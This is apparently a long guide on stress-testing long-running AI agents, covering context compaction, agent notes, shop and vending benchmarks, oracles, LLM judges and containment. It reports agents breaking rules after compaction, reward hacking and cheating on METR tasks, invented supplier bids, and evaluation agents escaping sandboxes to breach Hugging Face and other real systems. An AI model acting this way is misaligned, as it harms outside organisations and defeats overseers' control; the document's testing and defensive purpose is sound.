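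On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the Patriot loses its target at 50%, so it could run for only about 20 hours before failing. Army officials didn't work this out because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. Its designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 21 February, the Army told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it a day later. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

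An eight-hour test that recorded only whether the Patriot tracked its target would have found nothing wrong. If it had also recorded the shift of the range gate, testers could have calculated when the system would fail with one multiplication. Thousands of short runs would also have missed the fault if the test program restarted the system before each scenario, because restarting resets the clock. The Patriot's project office ran an endurance test, but GAO mentions it only among the steps taken after the attack.

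### Soak tests and how to shorten them

A soak test runs the system under ordinary load for days or weeks while a program records quantities such as memory use, response time and clock error. Trends in these quantities can reveal a fault before it causes a failure. Few companies can wait 200 days to release a product, so testers shorten the test by skipping idle time or raising the load.

A simulator skips idle time by moving its clock straight from one event to the next. In the warehouse, a night without orders takes no time to simulate. Skipping idle time misses faults that develop during quiet hours on the real clock, such as a background program leaking memory all night, a login expiring, or the carrier's server closing a connection after an hour of silence. Moving a clock forward can also expose a fault quickly. If testers had started the Patriot's counter at 100 hours, they would have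 seen the error within minutes, but they would have had to suspect the counter first.

Raising the load means sending more work per hour. If a program leaks memory on every order, ten times as many orders will expose the leak in a tenth of the time. Raising the load misses faults that depend on the clock, such as the Patriot's timing error, which grew with running time and not with the number of missiles. It also removes the quiet periods, and it can overload the system and cause failures that would never happen at normal load.

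Raising the load also changes what an AI agent has to remember. Suppose the company squeezes 200 days of orders into 20 simulated days. The agent still makes 8,000 tool calls, but its information about a supplier's delivery time has only 20 days to go out of date. If the agent starts each day with an empty history and reads its notes from the day before, the test also includes about 20 of these handovers instead of about 200.

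### Summaries that drop instructions

On a long run, an agent's history outgrows its model's context window, the most text the model can read at once, so the harness has to shorten the history. Most harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far, and the harness deletes the history and continues from the summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), compaction usually starts when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window.

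If each of the warehouse agent's 8,000 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens and the harness compacts the history every 160,000 tokens, a full run includes about 50 compactions, compared with one in a five-day test. Even if each summary had a 98% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would have only a 36% chance of remaining after all 50, assuming that nothing restores it once it's gone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that an agent can break a rule after its history is compacted. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted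 the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so restoring the rule did not fully reverse the effect.

They then inserted other instructions into long histories and compacted the histories. The summaries and other shortened versions kept only 17% of the instructions on average. But many of these histories were artificial. Those for ordinary chat each combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. The best method kept 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in programming tasks. In one set of histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) likewise describes summaries of a 96,000-token history as short and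 inconsistent.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested more directly whether the missing rule causes the violation. Each scenario gives an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some ordinary work and finally a request that conflicts with the rule. Across seven models, agents never broke the rule when they had the full history, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. For 81 of the runs with compaction, three models judged whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

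Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back. This is good evidence that the deletion, and not just the length of the history, caused the violations. The 30% figure depends heavily on Chen's use of very short summaries. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

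The effect of compaction also depends on where a company puts its rules. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, the fixed instructions that many harnesses keep out of the summary. When the same rules came from a user, it raised violations by 50 percentage points, and when they came from stored memory, by 45. Violations rose much less for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a social security number, than for a company's own rules. A warehouse agent that learned its payment limit from a manager's email is therefore more likely to exceed it after compaction than one with the limit in its system message.

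Salle and colleagues studied longer tasks with stronger models. In one task, agents rebuilt a program from its documentation and had to follow three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The average summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirteenth. Part of this rise may come from a changing mix of models, because few runs lasted that long and some models compacted more often than others. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.7 rules on average, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

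The agents' scores gave little sign of this loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the quality of their work. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover their progress by rereading their files, but not the rules, which exist only in the history. An oracle that checks only the finished product would not detect the lost rules. Their loss also didn't explain when agents started to cheat, because the observed cheating began before the first compaction.

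In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. This is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because many of these requests described the product, and summaries lost only 6% of requests for features. They lost 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. Even these losses are far smaller than those in the artificial histories, so 17% is probably too low for current agents in ordinary use.

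The warehouse company can test for this by sending the same forbidden request on day 2 and day 150. If the agent refuses on day 2 and complies on day 150, a program can check whether the rule was still in the agent's context. Harnesses can store rules separately and add them back after each compaction, which brought violations back to zero in Chen's tests. A similar method by Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions.

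### Whether drift settles

An agent can also move away from its instructions while its whole history is still available. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that this drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn of a conversation, they compared a model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for sticking to the goal. Let D be the divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

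ΔD = a + b × D

If b is negative, the divergence D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal lowered this level to 17.6.

The evidence covers only eight to ten turns with older, mostly small models. A negative b is also weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back, because random values also tend to fall after a high one. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent drop in the stable level after reminders, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In a more realistic test, in which three models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced the models' average divergence by 6% to 12%.

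These results don't contradict the studies of compaction, because the conditions were different:

| Test | Length | What happened to the history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a fixed goal | 8 to 10 turns | Kept in full | Divergence showed no steady growth |
| Inserted instructions | About 100,000 tokens in most tests | Compacted once | 17% of instructions kept |
| A rule followed by a forbidden request | A few thousand tokens or more | Compacted once | Violations rose from 0% to 30% |
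| Rebuilding a program | Up to 30 compactions or more | Compacted repeatedly | 0.9 of 3 rules missing at first, 2.65 later |
| Real programming sessions | At least one compaction | Compacted | 81% of requests kept |

Drift may well level off while the agent can still read its instructions. But compaction can remove an instruction in a single step, and a few steady turns beforehand do not show whether it will.

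### Errors in the agent's notes

Notes that an agent saves outside its context window survive compaction, including any errors in them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which memory that only grew became worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing entries that new information contradicted kept the answers accurate. The warehouse agent should therefore delete a supplier's old delivery time when it saves the new one.

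When an agent rewrites its notes, it can also make a claim look more reliable than it was. If a customer writes that she is allowed a 30% discount, the agent may later record only that she gets 30% off, leaving out that the claim came from her. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this kind of omission occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing the source's authority with each note prevented the resulting unauthorised actions.

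Any of these errors can occur without producing an error message. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) points out that a system can lose information while every component reports success.

### OutfitterBench: 200 days in a rental shop

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle commitments that use up later capacity. An agent manages a simulated shop that rents out tents, sleeping bags and other outdoor equipment. The agent starts with 27 items and 3,000 yuan, can buy from a catalogue of 46 products, and handles about 1,100 reservation requests over 200 simulated days, as well as walk-in customers. Because there is a limit on the money tied up in equipment, the agent often has to sell some items before buying others.

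Every rental affects later ones. If the shop's only tent is booked for Saturday, the agent should rent it out on Tuesday only if it will be returned and cleaned in time. The simulator lets the agent confirm bookings that it won't be able to fulfill. Each day starts with a new model session, so the agent has to rely on the shop's records and its own notes. After day 200, the simulator runs for 14 more days to settle outstanding rentals and debts.

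The score is the shop's cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus the shop's debts and initial value. Huang and colleagues ran seven models once in each of two simulated worlds and compared them with Calendar, a simple program with fixed prices and a fixed choice of 12 products. Calendar accepts a booking if it predicts that the booking will make money and the equipment will be ready. The table shows averages over the two worlds. Reliability is the share of bookings served, leaving out those that customers cancelled.

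| Manager | Value created (yuan) | Bookings served | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,557 | 253.5 | 96% |
| Calendar (fixed rules) | 1,120 | 156.5 | 92% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 947 | 206.5 | 94% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 736 | 263 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 636 | 296.5 | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | 155 | 238.5 | 81% |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 243.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 294.5 | 79% |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol did better than Calendar in both worlds. Luna and MiMo each beat it in one, and the other four models beat it in neither. DeepSeek served 41 more bookings than Sol but lost money, partly because it paid over five times as much compensation to customers. Opus was fairly reliable but charged too little, asking for a lower price than Sol in 75 of 77 pairs of matching bookings.

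DeepSeek's notes contain a clear example of an agent saving an error and later reusing it. DeepSeek had often applied the rule that equipment needs cleaning before the next rental. Late in the season, it found that a confirmed booking needed three chairs on a day when only one would be ready. It wrongly inferred from the confirmation that chairs could be rented out on the day they were returned, saved this rule in its notes and used it the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned when the customer arrived.

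Even the best agent, Sol, made conflicting commitments. It had one long-lasting lantern and accepted two bookings with overlapping dates, although it had just looked up the earlier one. The customer who booked later collected the lantern first, so the earlier booking fell through. Roughly 2% to 5% of the relevant confirmations by Sol, Opus and Luna left an earlier booking without enough equipment, compared with 14% to 20% for the four weaker agents.

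Agents also failed to act on their own plans. Luna considered buying a comfortable chair for about 36 yuan when it already owned a model that cost 103. It identified something it could sell to pay for the chair, but did not buy the chair until more than two months later. A week-long test could have shown that Luna's assessment was sensible, but not how long it took to act on it.

With only one run in each of two worlds, the order in the middle of the table could easily change. Sol's lead is clearer because it beat Calendar in both worlds and created more than twice as much value on average. The error rates are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether agents made more errors as the season went on. Because of the daily restarts, OutfitterBench tests an agent's use of notes and records more than its ability to cope with a growing history.

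### Vending-Bench: a year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is an older test of long operation in which agents stock a simulated vending machine, set its prices and pay its daily fees. Each task is easy, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after the model misread a delivery schedule.

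The second version of Vending-Bench covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

The results don't improve with every new model. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Opus 4.8 a step back in performance, though it behaved more honestly than earlier versions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. That is about 18% of the human estimate. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same amount to a competitive version of the test, but TechFeed lists Opus 5 second in that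 version, with about $7,000.

TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, which a score based only on money doesn't penalise. An average over five runs can also mislead a company that needs reliable operation, because four good years and one bankruptcy can produce the same figure as five mediocre years.

### Days, steps, hours and human task time

The length of a test can refer to four different things. The table gives rough values for the warehouse run, assuming that the agent needs ten seconds per tool call and a person would need three minutes to do the same work:

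| Measure | Warehouse run | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 200 days | Seasonal demand, expiring contracts, commitments that fall due |
| Steps | 8,000 tool calls | Growing history, number of compactions, errors saved to notes |
| Clock time | 22 hours | Background memory leaks, expired logins, clock errors |
| Human task time | 400 hours | How much work the run contains |

A run that is long by one measure may not be long by another. A run of Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, but TechFeed reports that it takes only 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The 200-day warehouse run ends after 22 hours of real time, so it would miss a fault like the Patriot's that depends on the real clock and becomes serious only after 100 hours.

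Human task time causes the most confusion. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a figure of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the model's real limit could be much higher.

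The 16-hour figure refers to a 50% success rate on separate tasks, and the model may finish a 16-hour task in far less time. So the figure also doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours without failing. A warehouse agent that completes such a task half the time could still lose a payment rule at its thirtieth compaction or promise the same pallets twice.

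## Deciding automatically whether a run failed

A test program can run the warehouse agent for 200 simulated days without anyone watching, but there also has to be a way to determine what the agent should have done. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and the method used to judge a run is the oracle. A calculator is easy to check because every sum has one right answer. An agent may handle the same request differently each time, and Huo and colleagues point out that several of its answers may be equally acceptable. Its oracle has to allow this variation and still detect real failures.

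Any oracle can raise false alarms or miss failures, but the main kinds tend to make different errors:

| Oracle | Warehouse example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and limits | The agent stops responding or makes over 200 tool calls in a day | Misses failures in runs that end normally |
| Final state | On day 200, every order has shipped and the accounts balance | Misses forbidden steps along the way |
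| Rules at every step | No payment goes to an account that is not on the supplier list | Misses anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Related runs | Renaming the suppliers doesn't change what the agent buys | Raises false alarms when the change should matter |
| Another system | The agent makes the same purchases as its previous version | Misses errors that both systems make |
| Language model as judge | A model reads the record and decides whether the agent treated customers fairly | Makes both errors, at rates that someone has to measure |

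### Crashes, limits and final states

Checks for crashes are very easy to run, but most agent failures don't look like crashes. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 versions of customer-service agents on shop and airline tasks. Of 1,485 failed runs, 96.5% ended normally, so a check for unfinished conversations would have caught only 3.5%.

A final-state check compares the state a run leaves behind, such as the orders in a database, with the correct state. It has to use the final state itself, not the agent's account of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the original scorer of their trade-records benchmark gave 0.987 out of 1 to both correct and invented records, and 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy log.

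Even an accurate final-state check doesn't detect when an agent completes a task by forbidden means. Suppose the warehouse agent needs a manager's approval for a $12,000 purchase, finds the manager's password in an old email and uses it to approve the purchase. The goods arrive, the orders ship and the accounts balance, just as they would have if the manager had approved it.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect final-state score and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Some violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The violations in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) include more serious ones, such as offering customers compensation without permission. Its judge model flagged 32 airline runs by GPT-5 that had earned full marks, and a review confirmed 30 of them. Few of the flags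 were false alarms, but this doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

Testers can extend the final-state check to cover damage an agent does while completing its task. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), an agent has to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The designers added other entries and check that these are still there, which catches an agent that deletes everything. This works only for damage that leaves a trace and that the designers anticipated.

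### Rules at every step

A program that checks a rule at every step can catch the use of the manager's password, whatever the final state. For quantities such as the cash balance, the program can also record the margin that falsification uses. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) combines both kinds of check by counting a run as a valid success only if the agent reached the goal and no forbidden action took effect. It logs attempts that the environment blocked but doesn't count them as violations. An agent that tries 50 times to pay a fraudster and is blocked each time could still pass, so the company may want to count attempts as well.

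Someone has to write the rules before the run. The rule "Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" doesn't stop the agent from adding the account to the list first. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a test of a food-ordering agent in which a customer remembers a dairy allergy but tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A rule that every order needs the customer's confirmation would pass this run, even if the agent never checked the order for dairy.

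Rules can also be too strict. The agents in *Willful Disobedience* had to use a calculator tool for all arithmetic, so a correct sum done without it counted as a violation. A company might want to know about such violations, but count them separately from serious ones such as password theft.

### Comparing runs and systems

Metamorphic testing compares related runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label. If it does, at least one of the two labels is probably wrong.

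*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests, which compare a model's answers to related inputs, on three language models using 36 relations between inputs. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for one relation 80% did. Some of these failures were false alarms, because a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence and the program that compares the two answers can be wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), mistakes in this comparison caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering.

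Two runs of an agent can also differ by chance, so the warehouse company would have to compare groups of runs. An agent that always buys twice as much as it needs would still pass, because it makes the same mistake in both groups.

A tester can also use another system as the reference, as in the search for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. When the two systems behave differently, either may be wrong, or both may be acceptable. They may also behave the same because they share a fault, especially if both use the same language model. A simple program with fixed rules is less likely to share the agent's faults, but it can only judge decisions that its rules cover.

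### How often model judges are wrong

A language model can judge behaviour that no rule describes, but its agreement with people varies widely. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods, with five models each, on 931 runs of phone agents that people had labelled as successes or failures. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. People agreed on 88.4% of labels before discussing their disagreements, so the best judges matched the final labels about as often as people agreed with each other.

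On the runs that nearly every method got wrong, one judge model mostly marked good runs as failures, while another mostly passed bad ones. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore produce quite different failure rates.

Some studies report higher agreement between judges and people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 phone-agent runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also reports almost perfect agreement, but it counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. A judge's accuracy also depends on the question. The judge in *iOSWorld* (2026) made no errors about taps and swipes, but it was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

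A judge can also locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed the individual steps that judges had flagged as errors. They agreed with the best judge on the error's location in 88% of cases, but accepted its explanation in only 65%. They didn't review runs in which no judge had flagged anything, so the study provides little evidence about missed errors.

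High agreement can hide those misses. If 1% of runs fail, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 99% of the time. Zhang, Wang and Lei instead measured how many real problems an automatic check found in their commercially deployed food-ordering agent. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 confirmed defects in another.

The judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use these scores and depended only on whether the conversation stalled and on a few fixed rules. The case is better evidence that the judge's findings were poorly connected to the verdict than that the judge was weak, and it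 comes from a single product.

Judges also need the right evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations with customer-service agents. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory and in 57.3% of all the conversations, so a satisfactory rating gave no information about success. A judge model that could see the tool calls and the company's policy did better on a larger set, where 20% of the runs it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all runs.

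Even this judge was unreliable when two agents had similar success rates. It preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs whose rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with under 1% of pairs with large differences. Averaging four judges didn't reduce the 31%, because they tended to disagree with the success rates on the same pairs. Some of these disagreements may not have been mistakes, because the success rates came mainly from final-state checks, while the judges also considered whether the agent had followed the policy.

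Judges may also favour models from their own developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored all agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, but the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to Opus favouring its own family, although the same gap would appear if GPT-5.5 were harsh on Claude. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that each of four judges favoured its own family most. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of favouritism, but it tested answers about child safety, not agent runs. The company can reduce the risk by using a judge and an agent from different developers.

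Small changes in the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two wordings of the same instructions for each item. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, and on two of them by enough to matter in practice, even after allowing for judges whose verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. The items were mostly ordinary texts, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that weaker judges of research and programming agents are very sensitive to wording. If the company changes its judge or the instructions during a campaign, the failure rate may change even if the agent stays the same.

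### Correcting the failure rate

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs really fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of good runs:

- 90% of 100 failed runs gives 90 correct flags
- 2% of 9,900 good runs gives 198 false alarms

The judge flags 288 runs, but only 90 of them (31%) are real failures. The apparent failure rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. The problem gets worse as failures get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

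People can correct the estimate by labelling some runs themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If c is the share of failures that the judge catches and a is the share of good runs that it flags, then

true failure rate = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1%.

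The company has to estimate a and c, and a small error in a can change the estimated failure rate a lot. Suppose people label 200 good runs and 100 failed ones, and the judge flags exactly 2% of the good runs and 90% of the failed ones. The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate of 0% to about 2.9%. With 2,000 good runs instead of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.2% and 1.8%.

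*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula's estimate becomes unstable when a judge flags good runs almost as often as failures, because c − a is then close to zero. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true failure rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei make this point about the batch in which people found 23 defects and the automatic check found none.

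For rare failures, it may be better for people to read all 288 flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. Reading the flagged runs would confirm the 90 real failures among them. If the sample had 500 runs and contained no failures, which would happen about 60% of the time, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed no more than about 58 failures, and so that the true failure rate was between 0.9% and 1.5%.

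Either method brings a person back into an unattended test. Pisupati and colleagues report that reviewing a run took 20 to 30 minutes, even though people only had to check the errors that judges had flagged. At 20 minutes each, 788 runs would take about 260 hours, and a 200-day warehouse run would take far longer to read. People also overlook failures. When two people read the same 80 conversations with the food-ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and only eight conversations were flagged by both.

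### One model, three scores

The scoring rule can affect results more than the judge's errors do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

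METR calculated the model's time horizon (the human task time at which it succeeds half the time) in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

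Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know whether an agent will do a job properly. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The two lower estimates also depend on detection, since unnoticed cheating counts as success. The warehouse company should decide before the test how to count runs that reach the goal by breaking rules, and report how many there were, so that readers can count them differently.

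### Sorting the failures

After removing the false alarms, the company has 90 failed runs, which could have 90 different causes or only three. Working out which failures share a cause is called triage, and programs can do much of it.

After a run fails, the harness first repeats it to see whether the failure recurs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports repeating each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed all ten times, though 62% failed at least six times. False alarms recurred in all ten runs about as often as real failures did (23% and 21%), so recurrence doesn't show that the oracle was right. Nor does a lack of recurrence show that it was wrong, because a failure that happens in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of not appearing in five repeats. The harness can also record every model output and replay it, which reproduces the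 original run but can't show how often the agent would fail again. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks offer little support for such replays.

Next, the program looks for the smallest set of conditions that still causes the failure. Delta debugging, a standard method in ordinary software, removes half of the conditions and runs the test again. If the failure remains, the program continues with the smaller set. Otherwise it restores the removed conditions and tries removing a different or smaller part. Suppose a warehouse run with 16 disturbances failed because of a wrong delivery time saved on day 12 and a supplier closure on day 160. Removing either one prevents the failure, so the program keeps both and eventually discards the other 14. Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the program must repeat the test several times after each removal.

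That is slow when one run takes 22 hours. The program can save time by restarting from a saved copy of day 159, with the delivery time corrected in the agent's notes. If the agent then copes with the closure in every repeat, the wrong note was probably part of the cause.

Finally, the program groups failures that have the same cause. Duplicate crashes in ordinary programs are easy to spot because they often occur at the same line of code, but an agent's failure may appear many steps after the decision that caused it. Grouping runs by the rule they broke is simple but unreliable, because one lost instruction can lead to several kinds of violation, and unrelated mistakes can break the same rule. A better test is to fix one suspected cause, for instance by restoring a payment limit that compaction had removed, and repeat all 90 runs. The runs that no longer fail probably share that cause, provided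 that they failed consistently before the fix.

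## Keeping an unattended test from affecting real systems

Containment is part of a stress test's design, like the generator and the oracle, because a failed run can do real harm if the agent can reach anything outside the test. If a warehouse agent's email tool works, for example, it can write to a real supplier. Stress tests add to this risk by deliberately creating conditions in which agents break rules, such as tasks with no permitted solution. In an unattended test, nobody is watching when that happens, and hundreds of copies of the agent may be running at once.

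In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had acted on real systems. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target, usually to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. They had switched off classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in released models, to measure the models' full capabilities.

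### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and meant to keep the agents apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck got around both restrictions and set up a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained production credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

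Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An agent's beliefs about how it will be scored can therefore change what it does during a run.

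OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An internal team noticed the message activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and staff then rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

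*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked the attack to its model on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI, because the outside researchers had agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response.

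### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs, including six in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The evaluations came from an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected to the internet.

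In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

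The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified all three incidents the next day. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Anthropic also halted training temporarily.

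### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, ten of which (about 8%) produced a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited real effect.

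| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open by design |
| Period | 11–13 July (Hugging Face attack) | From April | 25–28 July |
| Time to detection | 9 days | About three months for the earliest | Up to 3 days |
| What led to the discovery | Security alert | Search of old records | Security alert |

None of the three organisations was using a monitor that read the agents' work as it happened and could stop them. AISI's staff reacted fastest, ending every run within an hour of the alert.

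### What the agent can reach

The simplest precaution is to block outside network access by default. AISI now requires its staff to justify each exception. Agents may still reach the outside network through shared services that have their own connections, which OpenAI acknowledges is how its restriction failed. The warehouse company should therefore give each run separate copies of its database, mail server and other services.

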